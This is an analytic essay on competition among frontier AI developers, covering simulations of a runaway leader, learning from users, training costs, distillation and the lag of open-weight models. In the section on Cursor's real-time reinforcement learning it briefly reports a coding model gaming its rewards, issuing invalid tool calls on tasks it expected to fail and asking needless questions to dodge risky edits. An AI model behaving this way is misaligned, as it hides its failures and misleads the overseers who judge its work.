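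The 51 percent figure depends on how many of the runs included self-improving AI, so it would be a mistake to read it as a probability. Because *λx* could fall anywhere between −0.30 and 0.50, about 62.5 percent of the runs had self-improving AI, and under these equations such runs almost always diverge. The gap reached a hundredfold in 78 percent of the roughly 2,500 runs with self-improvement and in about 5 percent of the roughly 1,500 without it. If only a quarter of the runs had included self-improvement, the same two rates would have given an overall figure of about 24 percent.

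The upper limit of 0.50 is rough. Sytsma started from Forethought's estimates of how much automation could speed up software progress. He assumed that half of that progress matters for the economy and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader. This gives a yearly increase in the log gap, but *λx* multiplies the existing gap. The two agree only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. Above that, the equations make the leader pull away faster than the calculation supports.

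Even the 5 percent figure depends on letting *β* and *ρ* take any value from 0 to 1. Sytsma chose these ranges without data because he found no precedent for either effect. The simulations are better evidence about which mechanisms matter within the model than about how likely dominance is.

### Acting early and acting late

Sytsma also tested whether the follower could stop a leader that was on course for a hundredfold gap. One policy, "full-stack denial", restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and slows its research and construction. The other, "ecosystem containment", keeps the leader's AI out of other countries' markets through standards, procurement rules and similar measures. This table shows how often each policy prevented the hundredfold gap within 20 years when it began at a fivefold gap:

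| Policy | With self-improvement | Without self-improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Denial, weak | 3% | 30% |
| Denial, medium | 6% | 68% |
| Denial, strong | 12% | 93% |
| Containment, weak | 0.3% | 10% |
| Containment, medium | 0.6% | 15% |
| Containment, strong | 0.8% | 19% |

The results in the right-hand column come from only about 80 runs. Those in the left-hand column partly reflect how Sytsma defined the policies. Even strong denial lowers *λx* by only 0.06, and *λx* can be as high as 0.50, so the AI usually keeps improving itself.

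Starting denial earlier helped most when AI was improving itself. Strong denial then worked in about a quarter of cases if it began early, twice as often as when it began at a fivefold gap. Sytsma concludes that timing matters more than force. His results without self-improvement support this less clearly, because strong denial worked about equally well from several early starting points and, at a fivefold gap, worked three times as often as weak denial.

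### If the blocs were companies

The same equations could describe two AI developers, but several parameters would change. Reinvestment would probably be weaker, because a developer receives only what its customers pay, while a country's income includes all its gains from using AI, including what its businesses save. If close rivals keep prices near cost, a developer has little left to reinvest. The hardware loop is therefore more useful to a developer that already has some power over prices.

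A follower company can also spend more than it earns, because investors who expect it to catch up can pay for its chips. Investors could instead give most of their money to the leader, which would strengthen the loop.

Leads would probably also fade faster between companies, because developers in the same country can hire one another's staff, rent from the same clouds and study one another's public models. Their customers can try a rival's model without moving abroad. In the equations, *λx* and *λz* would both be more negative.

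However, a company, unlike most countries, can go out of business. A developer that could no longer afford its next training run might stop competing at the frontier long before the income gap reached a hundredfold. A company could therefore dominate other companies with a much smaller lead than Sytsma's threshold.

### What developers learn from their users

Whether the flywheel works depends on *β*, the amount that developers learn from use. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, is one of the clearest examples of this learning. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company retrains its coding model on users' reactions. Cursor collects billions of tokens from live use, turns the reactions into rewards, adjusts the model's weights and tests the new version. The cycle takes about five hours.

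The measured gains over the previous version were small. The model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 percent more often, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 percent. The signal is noisy, so training needs a lot of data, which favours products with many users.

The model also learned to exploit flaws in its rewards. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as a malformed command. The model learned to make such requests on tasks it was likely to fail, so those failures weren't penalized. Later it learned to avoid risky edits by asking unnecessary questions. The engineers had to correct the rewards in both cases.

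Larger gains are possible on narrower tasks. Cursor used similar methods on the model that suggests code as people type. The new version made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate.

Meta has run a slower loop for the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports on 15 successive versions of the model. Seven of the eight that Meta released after the public launch increased engagement in week-long tests. The largest gains were 8.8 percent in how widely people used the characters and 19.4 percent in how deeply they engaged.

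But users' reactions were too noisy to be the main guide, so Meta relied mostly on trained annotators who compared possible replies. A follower could hire annotators too, but they would have fewer real conversations to work on. More engaging chat is also different from the productivity gain that *β* stands for.

Better methods could raise *β*. According to *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), developers "still lack effective methods to learn directly from user interactions". The paper proposes training a model on how it revises its answers after seeing a user's next message, without needing separate ratings.

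Developers also can't use all the data that passes through their systems. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* explains that the company may train on consumer chats unless users opt out, but that it excludes business customers' data by default. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* likewise lets consumers choose whether to share their chats and coding sessions, and does not apply to commercial customers. So developers may get little training data when companies hand more of their work to AI, the kind of deployment Sytsma has in mind.

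So far, learning from use has not produced a lasting winner. Patel (2025) observes in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that earlier supposed flywheels, including chat engagement, did little to reduce competition among the leading developers. A fixed private dataset can also lose its value quickly. BloombergGPT, which Bloomberg trained on its own financial data, beat OpenAI's GPT-3 on financial tasks, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overtook it within a year, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication. Hosanagar, the article's main source, thinks a product that keeps learning from its users could keep its advantage longer.

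### When the customer does the learning

Sometimes the company that learns from users is the model developer's customer. Cursor built its Composer 2.5 model on Kimi K2.5, whose weights Moonshot had made public. Cursor improves its own product with what it learns from programmers, and Moonshot does not automatically get that knowledge.

This kind of learning can still help a developer if it makes customers reluctant to leave. In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) analyse an application company that adapts one developer's model and can switch to a newcomer's in a second period. The more people use the application, the more the company learns about working with the first model. This makes that model cheaper to adapt in the second period but doesn't improve it.

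The first developer also chooses how much to publish about its model. Published tools and technical details make the application easier to build, but some of them also help the company adapt the newcomer's model. If both developers charge the same fee in the second period, the company stays with the first only if its experience with that developer's model saves it at least as much as the published information would save it on adapting the newcomer's. For example, if the information cuts the cost of adapting the newcomer's model by a third, experience must cut the cost of adapting the first developer's model by at least a third.

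The developer's best strategy depends on *k*. When *k* is low, it publishes everything, charges a high fee and accepts that the customer will leave. When *k* is moderate, it keeps the high fee but publishes less, to make switching harder. When *k* is high, it cuts its fee so that the application attracts more use and the customer gains more experience. It can then publish more without losing the customer.

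In Sytsma's equations, this lock-in would slow the decay of a deployment lead rather than improve the technology. In the earlier example with *β* = *ρ* = 0.2, raising *λz* from −0.20 to −0.10 would cut the doubling time of the log gap from 26 years to 9. So even modest learning could matter if customers rarely switched.

Xu and colleagues do not estimate *k*, but they suggest measuring it by giving teams different amounts of experience with one model and comparing their costs on new tasks. They also find that the developer has more trouble keeping a customer whose experience carries over to other models. Cursor combines models from several developers with its own instructions and tools, so at least some of what it learns probably carries over.

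## Why building frontier models favours a few large firms

A large developer has an advantage even if it learns nothing from its users. Training is a fixed cost, so the developer with the most customers needs the least revenue from each to cover it. Korinek and Vipra attribute the AI market's tendency towards concentration largely to this effect.

### The arithmetic of natural monopoly

Suppose a frontier model costs $10 billion to train and a billion people want to use it. A single developer serving all of them has to recover $10 per user. If five developers split the market equally, each has 200 million users and has to recover $50 per user. Together they spend $50 billion on training instead of $10 billion, for models that do much the same thing.

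How much this matters depends on the cost of serving each user:

| Cost of serving one user | Average cost with one developer | Average cost with five | Extra cost of having five |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $15 | $55 | 267% |
| $50 | $60 | $100 | 67% |
| $500 | $510 | $550 | 8% |

The market is a natural monopoly in every row, because one developer can always supply it more cheaply than several can. But in the last row, customers might pay 8 percent more to have a choice of supplier, and a monopolist could easily raise its price by more than that. Expensive inference therefore weakens the case for a single firm.

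Developers also benefit from economies of scope, meaning one firm can make several products more cheaply than separate firms could. The same model can edit text, plan a holiday and check computer code. Adapting it to a new field costs far less than training a new one. A company that trained a frontier model only for lawyers would have to recover the whole cost from lawyers, so it would usually do better to adapt another firm's model.

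### Why identical rivals cannot recover their training costs

If the five developers' models are identical, the developers undercut each other until the price falls to the cost of serving a user, and each loses $10 billion. More sales would not help, because a sale at that price contributes nothing towards the cost of training. The same would happen with only two developers if their models were identical.

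The market came close to this in November 2024. On a popular leaderboard where users pick the better of two answers, OpenAI's top-ranked model had only a 57.7 percent chance of beating the fourth-ranked one. OpenAI had cut the cost of a given amount of output by 92 percent in less than 20 months.

Developers can survive if their models differ enough. A customer who values one model at $50 a year more than the next best will pay up to $50 extra for it, which would cover training in the example. A lead in quality has the same effect while it lasts. However, the OECD found in a June 2026 policy brief that models typically stay among the best for their price for only a few months.

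A shortage of chips can also keep prices above cost. Suppose customers want 100 units of work a day and two developers can supply 40 each. Both can sell everything they produce, so neither gains by cutting its price. *AI's compute wars* (Axios, April 2026) reported that the industry was not buying enough compute to meet demand, although the largest cloud companies expected to spend nearly $700 billion that year. Enough additional chips would bring back the pressure to cut prices. Until then, chip sellers can take some of the developers' extra income.

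A developer can also pay for training with money from its other businesses. Meta could give its Llama models away because it earns its money from advertising. Investors may also cover a developer's losses, particularly if they expect its rivals to give up first.

A developer without any of these advantages eventually has to stop building frontier models. Korinek and Vipra think rising training costs helped push Inflection, Adept and Character.ai into their 2024 deals with Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Each exit leaves the remaining developers with more customers and less pressure to lower prices.

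If only one firm survived, it might still have to worry about new entrants. An entrant would need to spend $10 billion before its first sale, knowing that the incumbent had already paid for its own model and could cut its price to the cost of running it. The threat of that price cut might keep others out even while the incumbent charged a high price. But AI models go out of date quickly, so the incumbent has to keep paying for training too. xAI had a model in the top three within 17 months of its founding in March 2023, which Korinek and Vipra took as a sign that a company with enough money could still enter.

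### What it costs to compete in 2026

Korinek and Vipra cited an estimate that the compute used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost $130 million. Spending on frontier training runs had been roughly tripling each year, and they noted that simple extrapolation could lead to trillion-dollar models by the end of the decade. At that rate, the most expensive run would have cost about $2.4 billion by July 2026. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg uses Epoch AI's database to estimate that the most expensive run by that date cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4. These estimates are very uncertain.

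The final training run accounts for only a small part of what developers spend on compute for research and development. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on this compute in 2024, of which only about 10 percent went to the final runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. Final runs made up about 12 percent of the spending at Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) and 23 percent at MiniMax, both Chinese developers.

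A follower that can see what worked for the leader may skip many of the experiments. In the extreme case, a company that had to pay only for OpenAI's final runs would have spent $500 million instead of $5 billion. Savings that large would make the market much less of a natural monopoly. MiniMax's higher share of spending on final runs fits the idea that followers experiment less, but Z.ai's share does not, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

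Total spending on compute has grown much faster than the cost of the largest training run. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure from July to September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. These totals include the cost of serving customers, so they overstate the fixed cost of competing. But a new developer that wanted its own one-gigawatt data centre would need about $38 billion up front.

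Anthropic has raised money on this scale. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the prospectus for the company's planned stock market listing, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. He puts its commitments to buy compute at roughly $800 billion. In *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, Tully (2026) attaches a smaller "$441 billion asterisk" to the company's growth. Even $441 billion is more than six times Anthropic's annual revenue at the third-quarter rate.

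Few companies have the resources to build frontier models. Epoch AI counted five developers at the frontier of computing power in late 2025: OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, and the AI labs within Google and Meta. Epoch AI says these five together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, so a cloud company or government with enough chips could still join them. A developer that relied on its sales for funding would find this harder. China's six leading AI companies together earn only about a tenth as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

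Yet the number of companies developing language models rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026, by the OECD's count. Over the same period, the price of AI of a given quality fell by nearly 80 percent. The number of developers offering the best performance at some price rose from two to eight in three years. Many companies can evidently afford to build a useful model, but only a handful can match the leaders' spending. The OECD still calls the market "highly oligopolistic", meaning that a few firms dominate it.

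### Chips, data and researchers

New developers may also have to pay more than established ones for the same inputs. Chip factories are expensive and slow to build, so a sudden rise in demand mostly raises prices at first. Large customers and companies that design their own chips may get supplies that a newcomer cannot.

Training data has become harder to collect. Korinek and Vipra cite a finding that 79 percent of American news sites blocked OpenAI's web crawlers, the programs that gather web pages. Google can train on YouTube videos and Meta on Facebook and Instagram posts, and both can restrict what rivals collect. Synthetic data, which AI models generate, can replace some of the missing material, but generating it takes compute, so a developer short of data needs more chips.

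Skilled researchers prefer employers with enough chips for ambitious experiments. A new company often has to pay extra to hire them away from the leading firms. Universities also have trouble competing. The share of new AI PhDs who went into industry rose from 21 percent in 2004 to 73 percent in 2022, which leaves fewer people to train the next generation.

### How large a model a monopolist would build

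The training bill is partly a choice, because a developer can decide how large a model to build. Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, work out what a monopolist would choose. Their firm picks the number of parameters *n*, the amount of training data *d* and the number of tokens it sells, *t*. If a dollar buys *E* calculations, its costs are

(6*nd* + 2*nt*) / *E*.

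The first part is training and the second is inference. Quality depends on whichever of *n* and *d* is limiting the model, so the firm increases both together. Doubling both quadruples the cost of training and doubles the cost of each token sold, but raises quality by only about 23 percent with the exponent of 0.3 that Hao and Merrill use.

Better AI models sell for more, but how much more is uncertain. In the baseline economic model, each doubling of an AI model's size adds the same amount to the highest price customers will pay. Training costs quadruple with each doubling, so further growth eventually stops being worthwhile. Cheaper computing makes larger AI models worthwhile. Even a monopolist has a reason to improve its product under these assumptions.

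Hao and Merrill calculate that profitable training spending could grow at most about 4.1-fold a year in the baseline version, or 7.6-fold if the price customers will pay rises in proportion to quality. Because Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows fivefold a year, they conclude that developers are spending too much under the baseline assumptions. But their limits apply to dollars, while the fivefold figure appears to count calculations. They also assume that a dollar buys 1.37 times as many calculations each year, so fivefold growth in calculations would require spending to grow only about 3.6-fold a year, which is within the baseline limit.

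Hao and Merrill acknowledge that the model leaves out competition. Competition could raise or lower spending. A small improvement might win many customers from a competitor, which would justify spending more than a monopolist would. But a developer that expected a price war after release might spend less.

### Could the market tip to one firm?

Korinek and Vipra worry that AI could follow the path of earlier online platforms. Many companies entered those markets and lost money for years, each hoping to be among the survivors. Most eventually gave up, leaving one or a few to earn monopoly profits. The causes included economies of scale, users' habits, data from users, and network effects, which make a service more valuable as more people join it.

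AI has similar economies of scale, and many people stay with the chatbot they already know. But network effects are much weaker, because a ChatGPT user gains little directly when someone else signs up. Learning from users may not protect the leader either. The economist Joshua Gans has shown that a company with less data can have the advantage if the benefit of extra data falls quickly enough. Recursive self-improvement, which is particular to AI, could still tip the market toward one firm.

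The market has already moved away from one-firm dominance once. When Korinek and Vipra circulated their first draft in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear technical lead. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that beat the original GPT-4. But OpenAI kept a large lead in users and income, so customers do not necessarily switch as soon as rivals catch up.

A market can go through a period of prices close to cost before it becomes concentrated. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) predicts that the AI market will come to resemble the electricity grid, with several providers, prices close to cost and most of the value going to users. It also compares AI developers to early railways. American railways had enormous fixed costs, and price wars in the nineteenth century led to cartels, bankruptcies and mergers.

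Korinek and Vipra suggest several ways to make the market less likely to tip towards one or a few firms. Regulators could require developers to share data, although this may conflict with privacy law. Common technical standards would make it easier for businesses to switch models, and a single subscription covering several developers would encourage people to try them. Regulators could also require developers to publish more of their research and give outsiders quick access to their best tools.

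These measures can have drawbacks. In Xu and colleagues' model, forcing a developer to be more open can reduce overall welfare when its customers learn a lot from using its technology. Open release could also spread dangerous capabilities, and fierce competition might tempt developers to neglect safety. Korinek and Vipra accept that safety may have to take priority over competition if the dangers become serious enough. Even if customers could switch easily, developers would still have to pay for training, so the market might have room for only a few frontier developers.

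### When suppliers and customers are also rivals

Korinek and Vipra's other main concern is vertical integration, in which one company operates at several stages of the supply chain. A cloud company that builds its own models could charge competing developers more for chips or refuse to supply them. In 2024, Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider while also developing competing models.

A developer could treat application companies in the same way. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) describes how a developer might give a competitor slower answers or a lower place in the queue. Outsiders would have trouble detecting this, and the developer could blame a capacity shortage or cite safety. The developer could also give favoured customers its best model first. OpenAI gave Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley early access to GPT-4, which may have helped them against their competitors.

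Integration can lower prices, though. Suppose the number of customers is 100 minus the price in dollars, and supplying them costs nothing. A monopolist that both owns the chips and sells the AI would charge $50 and serve 50 customers. If one monopolist rents out the chips and another sells the AI, the chip owner charges $50 per customer and the developer adds $25, so the price is $75 and only 25 people buy. Splitting up an integrated company helps customers only if it also brings more competition.

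Companies can be closely linked without merging. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of non-voting shares held mainly by "strategic business partners". A partner without votes might still have influence if it supplies chips or brings in customers. Authorities that looked only at mergers and voting rights could miss that influence.

Korinek and Vipra recommend closer scrutiny of exclusive contracts and stronger powers to block takeovers of start-ups in advance. They also suggest rules like those for public utilities, which would require developers to offer similar customers the same terms. The European Union's Digital Markets Act already imposes such duties on "gatekeepers", but a company must first meet the criteria for three years, a long time in an industry where a lead may last months. The OECD recommends monitoring AI markets in real time, because acting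 too early may hold back innovation and acting too late may leave a few companies entrenched.

*Competition in the age of AI* (2026), also from the OECD, finds some early evidence from the wider economy that sales tend to be more concentrated where AI innovation is more concentrated, though this is only a correlation. Companies that adopted older, non-generative AI showed no significant increase in market power.

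### Regulating what a dominant developer charges

If competition fails, governments could regulate prices. In *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (2025), the economists Athey and Scott Morton study a country that imports AI from a seller with market power. The seller can charge a usage fee, such as a price per token, and an access fee, such as an annual licence. Usage fees raise the cost of each product that businesses make with AI. Access fees discourage some businesses from opening, so consumers have less choice.

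A monopolist typically charges both fees. It sets the usage fee as high as it can without driving businesses back to human workers, so the fee depends partly on what displaced workers could earn elsewhere. If a government caps only one fee, such as the price per token, the cap might achieve little because the seller can recover some of the lost income through the other.

Athey and Scott Morton also identify a possible "double harm" to displaced workers. Cheap AI can reduce their real wages by taking over their work. If the seller later raises its price, their real wages can fall again, for example because goods become more expensive. Regulating both fees could make the country better off if it also helped these workers find other jobs. The developer's home country would face a different trade-off because it would keep some of the monopoly profit.

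### How many developers the market can support

A developer can stay in business only if its income, after the cost of serving customers, covers its training and research. If the industry earns *M* in total after serving costs and each equal developer spends *F* on training and research, the largest number that can survive is

*M* / *F*.

With *M* at $50 billion and *F* at $10 billion, there is room for five developers. If *F* rises to $25 billion and *M* stays the same, there is room for two. *M* also depends on the number of developers, because more competition usually lowers prices.

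Korinek and Vipra argued that rising training costs were quickly reducing how many developers a market of a given size could support. They also expected the market to grow, and could not tell which effect would be stronger. Anthropic's recent figures suggest that the two effects are roughly equal. Its compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year. Its revenue rose by 45 percent in the third quarter of 2026, which Mowshowitz considered disappointing, but revenue would still more than quadruple in a year at that rate. If market size (*M*) and training costs (*F*) grow at the same rate, the number of developers that can survive stays the same.

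Based on costs alone, we should therefore expect a small number of frontier developers, but not necessarily just one. Only one is likely to survive if training costs outgrow the market, or if models are so similar that competition between any two developers would push prices too low to fund their next models.

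## What keeps several developers near the frontier

Training costs may limit the market to a handful of frontier developers, but they do not determine how far ahead the leader will be. A leader keeps its advantage only until its rivals work out what it did. They can read its research, hire its staff, train on its model's answers or start from a model another developer has given away. Many customers, investors and governments also prefer more than one supplier.

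### How rivals learn from the leader

Developers have published many of the methods behind their models. DeepSeek reportedly spent less than $6 million on training R1, and *The End of the Foundation Model Era* attributes the low cost to techniques that any team could have read about. One is a "mixture of experts" design, which uses only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters for each token. Another is doing many of the calculations with 8-bit numbers, which need less computing power than longer ones.

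The $6 million for DeepSeek's final training run did not include earlier experiments. If that run took 10 to 23 percent of DeepSeek's research compute, as final runs did at the three developers Denain and Wu studied, the research compute cost perhaps $26 million to $60 million in total, still much less than the leading American developers spend.

Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. A group from OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021, and SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, describes an "exodus" from Meta's AI laboratory to the French start-up Mistral in 2023. People who leave cannot legally take code or weights, but they remember which experiments failed, and that can save a new employer a lot of compute. California, home to most of the leading developers, does not enforce most agreements that bar staff from joining a competitor. But this knowledge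 goes out of date quickly, and a developer can limit what departing staff know by telling each team only what it needs.

A rival can also learn from the finished product through distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. The rival sends the leader's model many questions, throws out the bad answers and fine-tunes its own model on the rest. Judging by the prices that the software developer Simon Willison lists, Claude Opus 5.5 costs about $20 per million tokens written, so 10 billion tokens of its answers would cost about $200,000.

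The follower still needs a capable pre-trained model of its own, and the copy is usually less capable than the original. Developers can forbid distillation in their terms of use, block suspicious accounts and hide the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, but these measures can't fully prevent distillation while the model is on sale to the public. The practice is reported among American companies as well as Chinese ones. Thinking Machines Lab, the start-up of OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, reportedly trained its open-weight model Inkling partly on answers from an older version of the Chinese model Kimi.

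Distillation depends on access to the model being copied, so if a leader sells its second-best model and keeps its best one private, rivals can copy only the second-best.

### Open weights and how far behind they are

With open weights, a rival gets the whole model and can build on it directly, as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers can use hundreds of models. Between January and December 2025, the number of developers with models there rose from 43 to 85, and almost all the newcomers had open-weight models. The number of developers with closed models stayed at ten from April onward.

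The number of companies hosting models on OpenRouter also rose, from 27 in November 2024 to 90 a year later. At least ten of them offered each of the 14 most widely available open-weight models. This helps customers, but hosts can undercut the developer that paid for the training because they don't have that cost to recover. Open weights therefore suit companies with something else to sell. Amazon, which released Ergo, rents out computers, for example. Alibaba publishes many open-weight models but kept Qwen3-Max closed, according to data from Epoch AI.

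Raschka measures how far behind these models are by counting the days from the public release of the first closed model that scored at least as high to the release of each model's weights. The scores come from an Artificial Analysis index that allows comparisons over several years. Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at its release, DeepSeek's R1 was 130, and Amazon's Ergo was 175.

Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the frontier when its weights were released on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, which is the source of the figure of about three months. The lag grew by 29 days because no better open-weight model appeared in that time. The lag is therefore smallest when a new open-weight leader is released. If a new leader appeared every 90 days, always 64 days behind, the lag would grow from 64 to 154 days between releases and average about 109.

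The estimated lag differs on other tests. Using a general index of capability that combines many benchmarks, Epoch AI found an average lag of three months in 2025 and four in the first part of 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of 4.4 months from METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a much longer lag on private benchmarks than on public ones, perhaps because developers can tune their models to tests they can see.

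Open-weight models seem to be further behind in cybersecurity. Britain's AI Security Institute, AISI, tested Zhipu's GLM-5.2, which came out in June 2026. It performed about as well as a Claude model from February on narrow tasks, and one from the previous November on longer simulated attacks. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which Epoch AI published in October, found that Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, scored where the closed frontier had stood six to seven months earlier.

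| Source | Test | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General index | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, early 2026 | General index | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
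| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |

It is harder to tell whether the lag is shrinking. AISI's range was narrower than the 6 to 10 months it had measured for earlier open-weight models. *How far behind is open-source AI?* shows the general lag falling from a peak of almost 10 months in December 2024 to between 2 and 3.5 months in 2026. But *How far behind are open models?* puts the smallest gap in January 2025, a month after that peak. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, so a single strong model may explain much of the disagreement.

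Mozilla also estimates that the length of tasks open-weight models can do doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. At those rates, open models would catch up in about 11 months. That forecast is doubtful because a developer that relies on copying has less left to copy as the gap narrows.

### What release dates hide

All these lags are between public models. Suppose a leader finishes a model in January and releases it in April, while a follower reaches the same score privately in June and releases its model in July. The public gap is three months, but the leader was five months ahead. The public gap understates the lead whenever the leader holds its models back for longer than the follower does. A leader is likely to do this if it tests its models for longer, or uses them for its own research before selling them.

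Claude Mythos Preview was the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic gave it only to trusted organisations, which used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. About five months after Mythos Preview was announced, Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3, which anyone could download, had similarly strong abilities.

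Zhipu presumably had little chance to train on Mythos Preview's answers, so keeping a model off the market does not stop rivals from reaching the same level. But the five months run from Anthropic's announcement. Anthropic must have had the model for some time before that, and the comparison doesn't count whatever it has built since. Fasano and colleagues also work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, though the separate estimate of six to seven months is similar.

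### How customers choose and switch

Followers also need customers. Customers on OpenRouter often switched between developers in 2025. Demirer and colleagues found that Anthropic's share of tokens peaked at about 50 percent early in the year. Google then overtook it, with just over 40 percent by midyear, and xAI took customers from both after releasing a cheap, fast coding model in late August. The ten most popular models in December handled about 60 percent of all tokens, and none had existed in February.

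The market looks more concentrated within each kind of work than it does as a whole, because different developers led in different fields. Economists often measure concentration by summing the squares of firms' percentage shares, which gives 10,000 for a monopoly and 2,500 for four equal firms. Programming, health and marketing, among others, scored between 3,000 and 5,000. Translation scored nearly 8,000, about what two firms with shares of 89 and 11 percent would produce.

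New models did not always win customers from rivals. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of the previous version fell almost as much as use of the new one rose, while use of OpenAI's and Google's leading models barely changed. Many customers seem to have chosen Anthropic before choosing a particular model. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was cheap but not at the frontier, mostly attracted new use. A developer can evidently keep some customers for a while after a rival's test scores pass its own.

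*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025), an earlier analysis of the same marketplace, found that applications commonly used several models at once. Demirer and colleagues checked this with data from Microsoft's Azure cloud. The share of Azure firms that used more than one model in a month rose from about 25 percent in mid-2023 to about 50 percent in mid-2025, but most of these firms still did more than 90 percent of their work with a single model. Almost all the popular models on Azure came from OpenAI at the time, so many of the firms may have been using several models from one developer.

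Customers also respond less to price than one might expect. Better models usually cost more, so it is hard to isolate the effect of price by comparing developers. Demirer and colleagues therefore compared companies that host the same open-weight model. A host that charged 10 percent more sold about 10 percent fewer tokens. If customers cared only about price, it would have lost nearly all of them. The estimate is rough because hosts differ in speed and reliability, and OpenRouter's software picks the host for some customers. But if price differences persist between copies of the same model, they can probably persist between different models too.

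Open-weight models cost 87 percent less than closed models with the same test scores, yet their share of tokens rose only from about 25 percent in January 2025 to 45 percent in August, and fell back to 25 percent by December. Either the tests don't measure something customers care about, or customers distrust the models for reasons such as privacy and support.

OpenRouter's data probably overstate how readily customers switch between models. Its customers are mostly young companies and independent programmers, and the service is designed to make switching easy. The data also leave out chatbots such as ChatGPT, whose users have less reason to compare models.

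Interest in open-weight models appears to have grown again in 2026, although the evidence is mostly anecdotal. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), the head of the software company Kong reported a surge in use over the previous quarter because the flagship models were "too expensive". The chief technology officer of Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, said cheaper models could do many routine tasks for up to 50 times less. One investor expected open models to eventually handle 95 percent of companies' queries.

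### Specialised models

If the best model for law differed from the best model for chemistry, there would be room for many developers. *Beyond Monoliths* (Quirke, Oozeer et al., 2025) argues that the industry should move toward this kind of specialization. It proposes adding "judge" models, which test other models for qualities such as accuracy and legal knowledge, and a "router", which uses the results to send each question to the most suitable model.

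A router can save money even without specialist models. Suppose 80 percent of a company's questions are easy enough for a model that costs $1 per thousand questions, and the rest need one that costs $20. Sending everything to the stronger model costs $20 per thousand, while sending it only the hard questions brings the total to $4.80. The company also no longer has to care which developer made either model, so a newcomer can win some of its work without replacing the main supplier.

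Quirke and colleagues also argue that specialists are easier to improve, since a narrow field needs fewer tests and a fix in one field cannot damage performance in another. Most of these researchers work for Martian, which develops model routers. They acknowledge that most people prefer a single product that does everything, so even a better specialist has difficulty finding users.

So far the division of labour has mainly helped large developers of general models. On OpenRouter in late 2025, Google led in just over half the categories of use, and Anthropic and then xAI led in programming. Many specialist models are fine-tuned versions of general ones, so they increase the number of products but not the number of developers that can train a frontier model.

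### Backers with more than one bet

Cloud companies have their own reasons to support several developers. A cloud company that depended on a single developer would have little bargaining power over prices, and it would lose much of its AI business if that developer failed or moved its work elsewhere. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* puts Microsoft's investment in OpenAI at about $13 billion and Amazon's in Anthropic at $8 billion. Google has also invested in Anthropic while developing Gemini. After the period that Demirer and colleagues studied, Microsoft's cloud began selling Anthropic's models as well as OpenAI's.

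When a cloud company invests in an AI developer, much of the money comes back as payment for computing power, so the company may keep supporting a developer that an ordinary investor would give up on. Amazon had a further reason to keep supporting Anthropic, because its stake was reportedly worth $60.6 billion by February 2026.

But an investor with stakes in two competitors gains little from a price war between them, so it might keep both in business while encouraging them to compete less. Developers that share backers could also run short of money at the same time if those backers lost confidence in AI.

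### Would AGI need an ecosystem?

Hamish Low combined several of these points in a 2025 criticism of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which one American developer automates its own research and pulls ahead of everyone else. Low argues that a developer cannot do this alone because it needs investors to pay for its data centres and other companies to build and supply them. To earn enough to satisfy the investors, it also needs many businesses that can adapt its models to how particular firms work.

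Each of these groups limits what the leader can do. Investors learn about its plans and can refuse it more money. Cloud partners can influence its decisions. Microsoft's support, for example, helped Sam Altman return to OpenAI after the board dismissed him in 2023. Customers use compute that the leader could otherwise use for experiments. If a developer has 100 units of compute and needs 60 to serve customers, it has 40 left for improving its own AI.

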